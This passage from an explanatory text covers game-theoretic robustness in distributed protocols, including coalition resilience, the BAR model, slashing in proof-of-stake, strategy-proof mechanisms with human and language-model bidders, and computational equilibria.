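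Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, extended the Nash condition to cover both problems. Let $s^*$ be the list in which everyone plays the recommended strategy, and let $s_C$ be anything the members of a group $C$ might do instead. The list is $k$-resilient if no group of up to $k$ participants contains anyone who gains from a joint deviation:

$$u_i(s^*) \ge u_i(s_C, s^*_{-C}) \quad \text{for every } C \text{ of at most } k \text{ participants, every } s_C \text{ and every } i \text{ in } C.$$

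A 1-resilient list is a Nash equilibrium. The list is $t$-immune if no group $T$ of up to $t$ participants can harm anyone outside it:

$$u_i(s_T, s^*_{-T}) \ge u_i(s^*) \quad \text{for every } T \text{ of at most } t \text{ participants, every } s_T \text{ and every } i \text{ outside } T.$$

Immunity differs from resilience in limiting the losses of participants who do not deviate rather than the gains of those who do. Halpern's bargaining equilibrium is $k$-resilient for every $k$ but not even 1-immune. A list of strategies is $(k,t)$-robust if it is $t$-immune and no coalition of up to $k$ participants can gain by deviating, no matter what up to $t$ others do, even if they help the coalition. A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust.

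Under Robert Aumann's older notion of resilience, from 1959, a coalition is a threat only if all its members gain. Abraham and colleagues consider it a threat if even one member gains, because that member may have hijacked the others' computers or threatened their owners. The two definitions give different results for the ten participants with the shared record when the funder pays all of them, 1 to 8 work, and 9 and 10 rest. If 8 and 9 swap roles, 8's payoff rises from 2 to 3 and 9's falls from 3 to 2. No coalition of any size can make all its members better off, so the arrangement passes Aumann's test, but the swap makes it fail the stricter one at $k = 2$.

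Coalitions can also share information. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) gives an example in which a player can pass and get 1, or guess whether a number is 0 or 1, winning 5 if right and losing 5 if wrong. A blind guess is worth 0 on average, so the player passes. Another player knows the number and can profit from a correct guess. The equilibrium holds if coalition members can only agree on strategies beforehand, but fails if they can talk during the game. The 2007 definition therefore lets them talk during the game.

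### How many faults the ten participants can survive

Under the original payments, nobody can get more than the 2 that each participant nets when everyone follows, so no coalition can gain. The record is preserved if two participants are absent, but not if three are. The equilibrium is therefore 2-immune but not 3-immune, and it is $(k,2)$-robust for every coalition size $k$.

So far, a faulty participant could only stay out. Suppose that following means signing each new entry, and that a faulty participant can also sign two conflicting versions of an entry, one giving a coin to Ann and the other giving the same coin to Bob. If each version has $q$ signatures from the ten participants, at least $2q - 10$ participants must have signed both.

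| Signatures the record needs | Absences it survives | Double signers needed for two conflicting records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |

Lowering the requirement from eight signatures to six makes following attractive to participants who doubt the others, but it leaves the record vulnerable to just two saboteurs. If a faulty participant may do either kind of damage, the record can withstand one faulty participant when it needs six signatures, three when it needs seven, and two when it needs eight.

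### Doing without a trusted mediator

Robustness is often easy to achieve with a mediator everyone trusts. Suppose a general must get one order, attack or retreat, to an army that includes traitors. The general tells the mediator, the mediator tells every soldier, and all the loyal soldiers do the same thing. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues asked when participants could get the same results just by sending one another messages.

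Their main example is a secret, such as the combination of a safe, split among three people so that all three shares are needed to recover it. Each person wants to learn the combination, and would most like to be the only one who does. If they are supposed to reveal their shares at the same time, a person who holds back while the other two reveal theirs learns the combination alone.

The remedy is to hide which round matters. In each round, a mediator deals new shares that encode the real combination with probability $\alpha$ and a dummy otherwise. Nobody can tell which until they put the shares together. If anyone holds back a share, the others stop for good. Suppose learning the combination together is worth 2 to each person, learning it alone 5, and not learning it 0. Holding back yields $5\alpha$ on average, while revealing eventually yields 2, so nobody gains by holding back if $\alpha$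 is at most 0.4. At that value the process takes 2.5 rounds on average. Two of the three gain nothing by colluding, since they still need the third share. The participants can then replace the mediator with a joint computation that deals the shares without showing them to anyone.

The designer has to know the payoffs to choose $\alpha$, but not when there are more participants. The table gives the number of participants that is enough to replace a mediator in any game while keeping a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium, with an example in which two participants may collude and two others may do anything.

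| Participants needed | If $k = t = 2$ | What else is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| more than $3k + 3t$ | 13 | nothing |
| more than $2k + 3t$ | 11 | known payoffs and a punishment |
| more than $2k + 2t$ | 9 | a way to broadcast to everyone at once |
| more than $k + 3t$ | 9 | cryptography |
| more than $k + t$ | 5 | cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys |

A punishment here is something the others can do that leaves everyone worse off than in the equilibrium, whatever the deviators do. In the last three rows the equilibrium is only approximate, so a deviator may gain a little. All rows assume that nobody can intercept messages between two participants.

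Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved in 2007 that these numbers cannot be lowered in general. For each number, there is a game in which fewer participants cannot replace the mediator on the same terms, although some games may need fewer. Ten participants who fear two colluders and two saboteurs must therefore accept an approximate equilibrium. If there are only five, they must also trust whoever keeps the directory of keys, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge shifts the trust from the mediator to the directory.

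### Punishments and breakdowns

The secret-sharing scheme works because participants stop as soon as someone fails to send a message. They also stop when a participant's computer has crashed, which punishes that participant and everyone else. *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2013) shows how much a protocol's resilience and immunity can differ.

A group of computers has to choose one of its members as leader. Standard protocols pick the computer with the highest identification number, which gives an owner who wants their computer to lead a reason to lie. In the proposed protocol, the computers first exchange their numbers and check that they all have the same list. Each of the $n$ computers then announces a random number from 0 to $n-1$, and the remainder after dividing the total by $n$ decides who on the list leads. If three computers announce 2, 2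 and 0, the total is 4 and the remainder is 1. Even if two of the three collude, the third one's random number makes every remainder equally likely. A computer that notices an irregularity refuses to recognise any leader, and the model assumes that nobody prefers having no leader.

The leader-election protocol is resilient against coalitions of all but one of the computers, provided that all the computers act in lockstep. If messages can be delayed, a coalition could wait to hear the others' numbers before choosing its own, and an exact equilibrium is then possible only against coalitions of less than half the group. The protocol is not 1-immune, because a single computer that crashes before announcing its number leaves everyone without a leader. The model allows for selfish participants but not Byzantine ones.

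### The BAR model

Aiyer and colleagues, who designed the backup service for dormitories, allow for three kinds of participant at once in their BAR model. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the protocol regardless of their interests, and rational ones deviate if they benefit. Later writers renamed the altruistic participants "acquiescent", since they may just be running the software they were given. Clement and colleagues explain that this mixture is hard to handle because protocols usually survive Byzantine participants by making everyone else do extra work, which selfish participants are unlikely to volunteer for.

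A protocol in this model must pass two tests. It has to do its job as long as every non-Byzantine participant follows it, and following it has to be in the interest of the rational ones. The second test needs a payoff that takes account of Byzantine participants, whose number, identity and behaviour nobody knows. Clement, Napper and colleagues, in *A Theory of BAR Games*, mostly use the worst case:

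$$\bar{u}_i(s) = \min_{|T| \le t} \; \min_{s'_T} \; u_i(s'_T, s_{-T}).$$

Here $T$ is the group of Byzantine participants and $s'_T$ is whatever its members do. The protocol is incentive compatible if no rational participant can raise $\bar{u}_i$ by deviating alone. Under the original payments, the ten participants' protocol is incentive compatible with two Byzantine participants, because following it is still worthwhile if both stay out, but it is not incentive compatible with three.

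This test is weaker than robustness, which requires following to be a best response to everything the Byzantine participants might do, not just in the worst case. Clement, Napper and colleagues chose it because they proved that robustness is impossible in a large class of systems, where any one participant may crash without stopping the service, sending a message uses resources, and the service needs at least one message between participants. Suppose a protocol for such a system tells Ann to send Bob a message. If Bob has crashed, the service works without him, and Ann could save resources by not sending it. Following the protocol is then not her best response, so the protocol isn't robust.

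This result does not apply to the ten participants because the funder pays only those who did the work. The proof covers systems in which a participant benefits only from the outcome, whoever produced it. Robustness may still be possible where a designer can observe work and pay for it.

### A shortcut in the Dolev–Strong protocol

Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong's broadcast protocol, a classic of fault-tolerant computing, shows what can happen when each participant has a reason to send fewer messages. The participants take turns as leader, and the leader sends a value to the others. All the working computers must accept the same value, or all conclude that the leader was faulty, even if up to $f$ computers are Byzantine. The protocol lasts $f+1$ rounds. Whenever a computer receives a value it has not seen before, it adds its signature and forwards the message to everyone who hasn't signed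 it. At the end, a computer that has seen exactly one value accepts it, and otherwise it reports a faulty leader.

In *BAR Primer*, Clement, Li and colleagues found that a computer can send fewer messages than the protocol requires. It forwards the message to just enough others that $f+1$ computers have it, counting those that have already signed. At most $f$ are Byzantine, so at least one of these works properly and will pass the message on to everybody. With ten computers, of which up to two are Byzantine, a computer following the protocol sends 81 messages over ten broadcasts with honest leaders, while one taking the shortcut sends 21. The broadcasts still succeed as long as the others comply, so the protocol is not a Nash equilibrium.

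Now suppose that every working computer takes the shortcut. The leader sends its message to three computers, two of which are Byzantine and stay silent. The third sees the leader's signature, works out that two more recipients are enough, and sends the message only to the two Byzantine computers. The leader and this computer accept the value, and the other six conclude that the leader was faulty. The computers therefore fail to reach the agreement that the protocol was supposed to guarantee.

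Clement, Li and colleagues repaired the protocol with three changes. First, each computer must send every partner exactly two messages per broadcast, adding blank ones if it has nothing to report, so that its partners notice any missing message. Second, if a computer falls short, its partners permanently stop sending it messages. The third change deals with a computer that would be happy to lose a partner because it would have fewer messages to send. When a former partner leads a broadcast and sends that computer nothing, the computer must send an extra "penance" message to all its remaining partners.

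The penance is just large enough to cancel the saving from dropping a partner. With ten computers and a cost of 1 per ordinary message, keeping nine partners costs $9 \times 2 \times 10 = 180$ over ten broadcasts. Dropping one saves 20, but the penance then costs 2.5 for each of the eight remaining partners, which is also 20. Nobody gains by dropping a partner, so the repaired protocol is a Nash equilibrium for participants who judge by the worst case, provided the broadcasts are worth their cost. If the leader gets no extra benefit, each broadcast must be worth at least the cost of 20 messages to each participant.

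If all ten computers could trust one another, the leader could send its value to everyone, and each computer would send 9 messages over ten broadcasts. Protecting against Byzantine participants raises this to 81, and protecting against selfish ones as well raises it to 180.

The proof also assumes that at most $f$ computers ever misbehave. A computer that goes offline once counts toward this limit, and the protocol provides no way for it to recover. Over several years, most computers in a real network would probably have at least one outage.

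### Confiscating deposits

Many blockchains rely on financial punishment instead. In a proof-of-stake system, the participants who approve blocks, called validators, lock up a deposit, or stake. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, the signatures are proof of it, and the system can confiscate the stake, a penalty called slashing.

Slashing is supposed to stop coalitions from forming. Signing conflicting blocks pays only if enough other validators do it too. Without a penalty, a validator could sign first and see who joins, but slashing means it loses its stake if too few do. If the stake is 1,000 and a successful attack brings in 1, the validator needs to be 99.9% sure that enough others will join.

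Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, argue that validators can find out whether enough others will deviate without risking a penalty. In their model, before anyone does anything punishable, rational validators can indicate that they are willing to deviate. They go ahead only if the willing ones have enough voting power to approve conflicting blocks and to keep penalties from taking effect. They can do the latter because a penalty takes effect only once it appears in a block, and validators approve the blocks.

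This plan is an ex post equilibrium, meaning that following it is a best response whichever validators turn out to be honest. If too few validators are willing, nobody deviates and everyone gets 0. No single validator can do better, because the number willing stays too low whatever that one does. If enough are willing, each of them gets the gain from a successful attack, which is the most anyone can get in the model. The result holds for any stake size and any positive gain. Chung and Liu-Zhang extend it to systems that reward informers and to rules that punish more than double signing.

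Honest behaviour by everyone can also be an equilibrium. If no one else is willing, a validator without great voting power neither gains nor loses by being willing, so the honest equilibrium is weak. Slashing was meant to make it strict by penalising the first step.

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised and say it is not meant for use. It requires more voting power than an attacker needs to get conflicting blocks approved. The model also leaves out transaction fees and any fall in the currency's value after an attack. Such a fall could cost the attackers far more than a small gain. A court could still punish the attackers, or a vote could restart the ledger without them, and Chung and Liu-Zhang suggest that such action outside the protocol may be the only effective remedy. Slashing remains useful against carelessness, such as running two computers with the same signing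 key.

### When no validator is honest

*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) assumes that validators will collude if it is profitable, and examines what users of the ledger can still rely on. The system has $3f+1$ validators, of which $f$ are Byzantine and the rest rational. With ten validators, three are Byzantine, seven are rational, and a block needs seven signatures.

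Earlier work showed that no protocol can keep users safe in this situation if they accept any block with enough signatures without communicating further. Avarikioti and colleagues therefore add record-keepers, which are computers that store signed blocks and pass them on but have no vote or stake. At least one must be honest and always online, though nobody needs to know which one.

A user who receives a signed block forwards it to the record-keepers and waits for twice the longest time a message can take. If no conflicting block has arrived by then, the user accepts the block. The wait gives the block time to reach the honest record-keeper and then every other online user. Users who were offline get it when they return. Anyone who later receives a conflicting block will have seen both and will accept neither. Therefore, no two honest users can accept conflicting ledgers, whatever the validators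 do.

The drawback is that the ledger may stop working, because a user who has seen a conflict freezes permanently. Avarikioti and colleagues argue that this would be expensive to cause. Two conflicting blocks with seven signatures each share at least four signers, and only three validators are Byzantine, so at least one rational validator must have signed both. That validator loses its stake, and the attacker has to pay it nearly that much in compensation.

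Keeping individual transactions out of the ledger is cheaper. The seven signers of a block share its fees equally. Suppose users offer fees of 100 in total, and the three Byzantine validators want to leave out transactions whose fees add up to $c$. The four rational signers together lose $4c/7$ and want at least that much in return. The Byzantine signers earn $3(100-c)/7$ from the rest of the block, so they can keep paying for the omission out of their own rewards as long as $c$ is below about 43. A user can overcome this by offering a fee of at least three quarters of all the other fees combined, unless the attackers also spend money of their own.

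The argument that nobody will cause a freeze depends on slashing, but the guarantee against conflicting ledgers does not, because users who freeze cannot be cheated and validators therefore have nothing to gain from double spending. Avarikioti and colleagues assume that a validator who signs both blocks loses its stake, but Chung and Liu-Zhang object that a large enough coalition could prevent this. An attacker who could assure rational validators that they would keep their stakes might have to pay them very little to help stop the ledger.

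## What rationality is taken to mean

Rewards and penalties only work on participants who respond as the designer expects. The models discussed so far assume that participants are rational, meaning that they maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs. A real participant may not see which strategy maximises its expected payoff, or may lack the computing power to work it out. A participant may also reason further than the Nash condition requires, and find reasons to depart from a protocol that satisfies it.

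### Do people find the best strategy?

It is hard to test whether people choose a best response, because some belief about what others will do can usually justify whatever they did. Researchers avoid this problem by studying mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that a person can never do better by lying, whatever they believe about the others. Economists call these mechanisms strategy-proof.

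One example is deferred acceptance, which many school districts use to assign students to schools. Applicants and programmes rank each other. Each applicant applies to their first choice, and each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and this repeats until no one is rejected. Proving from this description that honesty is a dominant strategy takes some work, but *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) gives an equivalent description that makes it almost immediate. Everyone else's rankings determine which programmes are open to an applicant, and the applicant gets whichever of these they ranked highest. A false ranking can't open any more programmes, so it can't get the applicant a better one.

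Graduate psychology programmes in Israel adopted a version of this mechanism in 2014. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the rankings that applicants submitted in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*. Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. A scholarship was worth up to about $23,000 a year, carried prestige and had no conditions. Programmes never saw the rankings, so asking for money could not make a bad impression. Almost everyone should therefore have ranked the funded place above the unfunded one in the same programme.

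In 2014 and 2015, applicants submitted 704 rankings that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of these (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had told applicants in every email and letter that a false ranking could only hurt them.

Of the 289 rankings that included several such programmes, 24 put the funded place first for one programme and not for another. Not wanting funding would not explain these rankings, though it might explain some of the others. A wish to keep lists short could explain leaving out a funded place but not ranking it lower, as 73 applicants did. Hassidim and colleagues think the applicants misunderstood the mechanism. In a telephone survey, those who said they had moved a programme up or down often explained that they wanted to improve their chances of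 admission, which a false ranking cannot do.

Most of these mistakes probably made no difference to the applicant's result, though some applicants did lose a funded place. Only 60 of the 1,128 places filled in the two years came with funding, and an applicant with no chance of funding gets the same place whether or not they ask for it. Applicants whom no programme found acceptable were twice as likely to make the mistake. Honesty is never worse than lying here, but an applicant who is sure of being turned down for funding gains nothing from it and so has little reason to be careful.

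Mistakes matter more when participants depend on one another. If each of the ten participants with the shared record had a 20% chance of mistakenly breaking the protocol, the record would work only about 68% of the time.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

Some strategy-proof mechanisms are easier to understand than others, and Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a way to identify them. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where another strategy first departs from it, the worst possible result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best possible result of the other strategy. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy.

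Suppose a bidder in a sealed-bid second-price auction values the object at $10. Bidding $10 might win nothing, while bidding $11 might win the object for $2, so the best result of overbidding is better than the worst result of bidding honestly. To see that $10 is the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids the others might make.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Suppose a bidder values the item at $10. When the price is $7, quitting yields nothing, and staying until $10 can't do worse than that. Once the price is above $10, staying can't do better than quitting. The bidder can therefore decide whether to stay without considering separately each way the others might bid.

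Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Some groups played the sealed-bid auction and others the clock auction. They then played a less familiar version in which the winner also paid a random surcharge. Finally, the students divided four cash prizes whose values everyone could see. In one version, they submitted rankings and a computer assigned the prizes in order of priority. In the other, they took turns picking. Li later ran the prize game once with 404 new participants and stakes twelve times as high.

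| Game | What the figures measure | Sealed bids or rankings | Clock or taking turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auction, rounds 1–5 | average error in the price | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction, rounds 6–10 | average error in the price | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge, rounds 1–5 | average error in the price | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Prizes, ten rounds | games with the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |
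| Prizes, one round with high stakes | games with the wrong outcome | 40% | 8% |

The price errors are large compared with the profit of about $4 that a winner could expect against honest bidders. In the prize game, the most common mistake was to rank the second-best prize first.

The experiment does not show that Li's theory explains the difference, because a clock auction differs from a sealed bid in several ways. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) repeated the auction part and changed one feature at a time. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, summarises the results. About half the improvement came from a version that is not obviously strategy-proof, in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock determine the result. Letting people bid during the clock, the feature that makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, added only 12%,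 which was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals quit accounted for almost 40%.

Zhang proposes that people recognise a dominant strategy by comparing it with similar strategies. Suppose a bidder values an object at $3.50, bids must be in whole dollars, and a tie means no sale. The dominant bid is $4. Comparing it with $7 means considering rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, whereas comparing it with $5 means considering only a rival bid of $4. Against that rival, a $5 bid would win the object for $4 and lose 50 cents. A bidder who keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid ends up at $4. A clock auction encourages such comparisons because at each price the bidder decides whether to quit now or stay one step longer.

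The two theories disagree about some games. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is clearly best, but it is not obviously dominant under Li's definition, because it could yield as little as 10 while picking 9 could yield 209. A Sudoku puzzle counts as simple under the same definition, because the solver has no other player to think about. Li acknowledged that any multiple-choice maths quiz also has an obviously dominant strategy. Zhang's account fits the replication, but the replication came first, and its participants may have learned from watching the clock. Zhang has designed a new experiment but has not yet run it.

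In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) compared the two auctions by having three copies of a language model bid against one another, with values between $0 and $49. In the sealed-bid auction, all four models tested bid below their value on average. With a clock, the average gap shrank from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma 3, from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o, from $1.60 to $1.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from $0.50 to $0.10 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The clock did not show when rivals quit, so the models could not have improved by watching them.

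Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that still make mistakes, and found that more capable models already bid almost honestly. Similarly, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports an average error of 1.4% for GPT-5-mini in a sealed-bid auction, compared with 9.3% for people.

Some apparent mistakes could be sensible responses to distrust. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, a dishonest auctioneer who sees a bid of $100 can invent a rival bid of $99, so a suspicious bidder should bid less than their value. In a clock auction, the auctioneer doesn't know when the bidder will quit, so staying until the price reaches one's value is still best even if the rivals are imaginary. Li proved that an organiser can carry out a rule using only promises that each participant can check if and only if the rule has an obviously strategy-proof version.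 But distrust does not explain the usual laboratory result, which is that people in sealed-bid auctions tend to bid too much.

### Explaining the incentives

If people make mistakes because they don't understand a mechanism, explaining it should help. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found a case in which it did the opposite. Their task involved no other players. The computer chose a red or a blue urn, told the participant the probability of red, and asked the participant to report it. The report determined the chance of winning $8. A participant who reported $q$ won with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. If the true probability of red is $p$, the overall chance of winning is

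$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. The table shows the chances when the true probability is 80%.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz and colleagues told all participants that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 students also saw the chance of winning that each report gave, and 41.5% of their reports were false. In a group that did not see the chances, 21.7% were false. A third group learned the chances from feedback after each round. Its rate of false reports began at 21.7% and reached 34.2% in the last two rounds.

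The false reports in the first group tended towards 50%. Participants may have been unable to combine the two chances into one. A fourth group had a calculator that did this for them, and 32.5% of its reports were false, which suggests that arithmetic was at most part of the problem. Alternatively, some participants may have preferred a guaranteed 75% chance of winning to an average chance of 84%. One of them explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance whichever urn came up. If that was a considered preference, the participant was choosing well and the designer had assumed the wrong payoffs.

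The penalty for a false report was also small. Reporting 70% instead of 80% reduced the chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents.

Danz and colleagues propose that a mechanism should pass two practical tests as well as the theoretical one. Information about the incentives should make people more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the rewards should pick the one that is best in theory. The urn task failed both practical tests. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews other experiments and concludes that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs are not incentive compatible in this practical sense.

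Explanations sometimes help. When Zhu and colleagues expanded the instructions for deferred acceptance with a short explanation of why honesty is safe, the language models' ranking errors fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. Their explanation gave a reason to be honest, whereas participants in the urn task received a table of alternatives.

### Equilibrium with limited computing power

Even a participant who understands a protocol perfectly may be unable to carry out the best deviation, and many protocols depend on this. A blockchain participant signs messages with a secret key, and anyone could eventually forge the signature by trying every possible key. If the possible strategies include this search, honest play is not an equilibrium.

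Katz describes how cryptographers modify the definition. Let $k$ be the security parameter, which can be thought of as the length of the key in bits. A strategy is now a computer program $M_i$ whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$. This excludes trying every key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A list of programs $M$ is a computational Nash equilibrium if, for every participant $i$ and every permitted program $M_i'$,

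$$u_i(k, M_i', M_{-i}) - u_i(k, M) \le \varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $k$.

The allowance $\varepsilon(k)$ is needed because a participant can always guess the key. If forging a signature is worth $1,000,000 and the key has 128 bits, a single free guess is worth about $3 \times 10^{-33}$ dollars. This is greater than zero, so honest play is not an exact equilibrium. In an ordinary ε-equilibrium, ε is fixed, but here the designer can make the permitted gain as small as they like by using a longer key.

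The definition describes only what happens as keys get longer, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether 128 bits is enough. Katz knows of no general result on when such equilibria exist, whereas Nash's theorem guarantees an ordinary equilibrium in every finite game. The definition also averages over luck, so honest play can count as an equilibrium even though a participant who happened to guess the key, which is very unlikely, would have every reason to use it. Gillat Kol and Moni Naor proposed that honest play should remain an equilibrium after anything that could happen while everyone follows the protocol, however improbable. Katz objects that this rules out some protocols that seem rational to follow.

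### Charging for computation

The computational definition limits how much a program can compute but sets no penalty for computation within that limit. Even a tiny penalty can change which strategy is best.

In Abraham, Dolev and Halpern's leader-election protocol, each computer announces a random number, and the total determines the leader. If the others choose at random, a computer has the same chance of leading whatever it announces. So if drawing a random number reduces its payoff even slightly, it should always announce 0. But if several computers do this, the others can predict their numbers.

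With the charge, the announcement stage has no equilibrium. A computer that randomises in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from each number it might announce, so it could avoid the charge by always announcing one of them. If no computer randomises, any computer that would not be the leader could switch to the number that makes it the leader.

In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, Groce and Katz found a similar problem in an earlier analysis by Gilad Asharov, Ran Canetti and Carmit Hazay. Ann and Bob each have a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and want to know whether their bits match. Each player gets 1 for being the only one with the right answer, −1 for being the only one with the wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. Asharov and colleagues had shown that no protocol for this case can be both fair and reliably correct.

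Groce and Katz point out that Ann and Bob have no reason to run a protocol. If a trusted third party told both of them the answer, each would get 0. If both guessed, each would be right alone a quarter of the time and wrong alone a quarter of the time, which also averages 0. If running the protocol took any effort, guessing would be the better choice.

Now suppose that each of them gets a payoff of 1/2 when both are right. Learning the answer together yields 1/2 and guessing yields 1/8, so a protocol is worth running as long as running it takes less than 3/8 off each one's payoff.

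### Reasoning further than Nash requires

In 2004 Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague used secret sharing to argue that being a Nash equilibrium is not enough to make a protocol credible. If three people share a safe's combination and need all three shares to recover it, revealing the shares at the same time is not an equilibrium, because a person who withholds their share while the others reveal theirs is the only one who learns the combination.

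Suppose instead that any two shares are enough to learn the combination. As before, each person gets 2 if all three learn it and 0 if nobody does. If only two people learn it, they each get 3 and the third gets −1. The table shows one person's payoffs.

| How many of the other two reveal | Payoff from revealing | Payoff from withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

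If both of the others reveal, everyone learns the combination whatever this person does, so "everyone reveals" is a Nash equilibrium. But withholding weakly dominates revealing, because it is never worse and sometimes better. A person who thinks there is even a small chance that exactly one of the others will reveal should withhold. If all three reason this way, nobody learns the combination.

The Nash condition misses this because it assumes that the others will certainly follow the protocol. Common knowledge of rationality also does not rule out revealing, because it eliminates only strongly dominated strategies. Halpern and Teague therefore required a protocol's strategies to survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies.

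Katz doubts that this is the right requirement, partly because such reasoning can leave everyone worse off. In the game below, the first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann plays up | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| Ann plays down | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ann playing up and Bob playing left is an equilibrium that gives each player 10. But down is never worse for Ann than up, and it is better if Bob plays right. If Bob expects her to rule out up, he plays right, and each gets 2. Katz suggests requiring instead that the protocol's strategies remain best responses when there is a small chance that others make mistakes. "Everyone reveals" does not meet this requirement when two shares are enough, because a small chance that exactly one of the others reveals makes withholding better.

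The remedy is again to hide the real round among dummy ones, so that each round is real only with probability $\alpha$, and to stop permanently if anyone withholds a share. When two shares are enough, a person who withholds in a real round still gets 2 because everyone learns the combination, but withholding in a dummy round ends the process and yields 0. Withholding in the first round therefore yields $2\alpha$ on average, while revealing eventually yields 2. Revealing is strictly better if $\alpha$ is below 1 and the others follow the protocol.

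The players must not know in advance which round will be the real one. In a round that everyone knows is the last, the others can no longer punish withholding by stopping, so revealing is again weakly dominated by withholding. If everyone therefore expects no shares in that round, the previous round effectively becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it.

Groce and Katz extended the method to two people who want to compute something from their private information. In the example with two bits, a preliminary computation secretly chooses the round in which the true answer first appears. The protocol gives Ann and Bob random bits before that round and the true answer from then on. Each needs a message from the other to read their next bit, and Ann reads hers first. If one of them stops, the other uses the last bit they read.

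Suppose that both being right is worth 1/2, and that the answer has not appeared in an earlier round. Ann reads her bit and considers stopping. With probability $\alpha$, her bit is the answer and Bob has only a random one. He is then wrong half the time, so she gets 3/4 on average. Otherwise they both have random bits, and she gets 1/8. Stopping therefore yields

$$\frac{3}{4}\alpha + \frac{1}{8}(1-\alpha),$$

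while continuing yields 1/2, so stopping doesn't pay if $\alpha$ is at most 0.6. Bob always reads his bit second, so he can never get ahead of Ann by stopping.

With the earlier payoffs, where both being right is worth 0, stopping yields $\alpha/2$ and continuing yields 0, so Ann would stop however small $\alpha$ was. Groce and Katz proved that the method works for any function and any payoffs of this kind if each person would strictly prefer to cooperate with a trusted third party, given how the other would guess if the computation failed. The result is a computational equilibrium, partly because the answer has a tiny chance of never appearing, about one in a trillion with $\alpha = 1/2$ and 40 rounds.

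Groce and Katz's protocol depends on the assumption of rationality. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two people cannot, in general, guarantee that either both or neither will learn the answer if one of them may behave arbitrarily. The protocol does not protect Bob from someone who would give up their own payoff to keep him from learning the answer.

### Following by default

Many participants never consider deviating, because they run software that follows the protocol and don't change it. Katz mentions models in which some players follow the protocol "out of altruism or laziness". *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* (Shneidman, 2008) distinguishes the participant, who has preferences, from the node, the computer that acts for the participant. A node may keep following the protocol even when its owner would gain by deviating.

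Shneidman describes how researchers showed in 1999 that a computer could speed up its own downloads by confirming receipt of data that had not yet arrived. Each version of the trick required changing 11 to 45 lines of code. Shneidman presumes that the trick never became common, since widespread use would have brought the internet to a halt.

The other case is SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to search for signals from extraterrestrial life and ranked the volunteers by how much work they submitted. About a tenth of users said competing for a high score was their main reason for taking part. Someone modified the software to submit junk as finished work, and others shared the modified version through websites, chats and emails.

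Users who keep the default software could be called rational if the effort of switching is counted against the gain. If a modified program would gain someone $5 but take an afternoon to write, leaving the software alone may be their best response. Once somebody publishes the program, switching takes a few minutes, so a rational user should switch, while a habitual user would not. Some SETI@home users did switch when it became easy, but Shneidman does not report what share.

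This explanation is informative only if the cost of switching can be estimated separately from the behaviour. If an analyst may assume whatever cost fits the behaviour, keeping any default counts as a best response, and no observation could show that participants are not rational.

The difference between rationality and habit matters to a designer. If the funder pays all ten participants whenever the record works, following the protocol is not an equilibrium. But the record still works if eight of them follow it out of habit. The funder might then believe that the payments are well designed, and would discover the error only when one of the eight found an easy way to stop.

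Participants who comply out of habit are also following their software rather than the protocol. If the developers release a version that behaves differently, everyone who installs updates automatically will deviate at the same time, and the Nash condition does not cover joint deviations. For these users, compliance depends on whether the developers would gain by changing the default.

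## When payoffs are not known: private costs, bribes and outside bets

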